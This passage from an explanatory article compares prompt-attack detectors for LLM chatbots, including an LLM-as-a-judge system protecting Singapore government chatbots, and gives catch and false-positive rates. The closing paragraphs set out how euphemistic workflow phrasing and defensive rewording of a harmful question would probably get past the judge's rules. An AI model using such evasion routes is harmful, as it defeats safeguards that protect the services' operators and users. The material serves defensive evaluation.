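This could work well for euphemisms that lead to explicit answers, because the answer reveals what the request meant. But the collection stores only attacks, with no examples of acceptable requests. Once it contained "tidy the books", it could flag honest bookkeepers, as a blocklist does. The tests would not reveal this problem, because the 1,000 harmless prompts were safe instructions written by ChatGPT, some with added role-play. Chang and colleagues tested known jailbreak methods, including automated ones that adapt to the main model, but not euphemism.

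An operator can also write the rules into the prompt of a general-purpose model and have it reason through each case. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes such a judge, which Singapore's government uses to protect its public-service chatbots. The judge ignores any fictional, academic or historical framing and classifies the core request. It then writes a draft verdict, criticises it, and gives a final verdict and a confidence level. It reads the whole conversation, so it could detect an earlier remark that the auditor must not see certain invoices.

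The team tested it on 159 attacks and 770 harmless messages from real traffic. The false positive rates in the table follow from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False positive rate | Time per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 15.7% | 4.8% | 0.04 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 73.6% | 1.9% | 0.53 s |
| Judge using Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 86.8% | 3.9% | 1.52 s |
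| Judge using Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% | 4.8% | 2.02 s |
| Judge using GPT-5.1 | 78.6% | 0.4% | 4.04 s |

The judges generally caught more attacks than the specialised guards, but they were slower. Turning on built-in reasoning mode did not improve any judge's F1 score, perhaps because the prompt already made the judges reason in steps. Combining several judges helped only a little, and the best group of four did worse than the best group of three. With only 159 attacks, small differences between judges may be due to chance.

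The attacks used invented emergencies, fiction, role-play and instructions hidden in code, and none relied on euphemism alone. An automated attacker refined them against the chatbots but not the judge, so the results don't show how well the judge would resist someone who had studied its rules.

Those rules would probably let the euphemistic request through. The prompt treats workflow instructions, such as formatting a table or restoring an earlier version, as legitimate, and "help me tidy the books before the audit" reads like one. For questions about harmful subjects, the judge checks for defensive words such as "identify" or "protect against". It would probably flag a trainee's question about how people falsify accounts but allow one about how to identify falsified accounts. A forger could also ask the second question, one of the tactics Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested.
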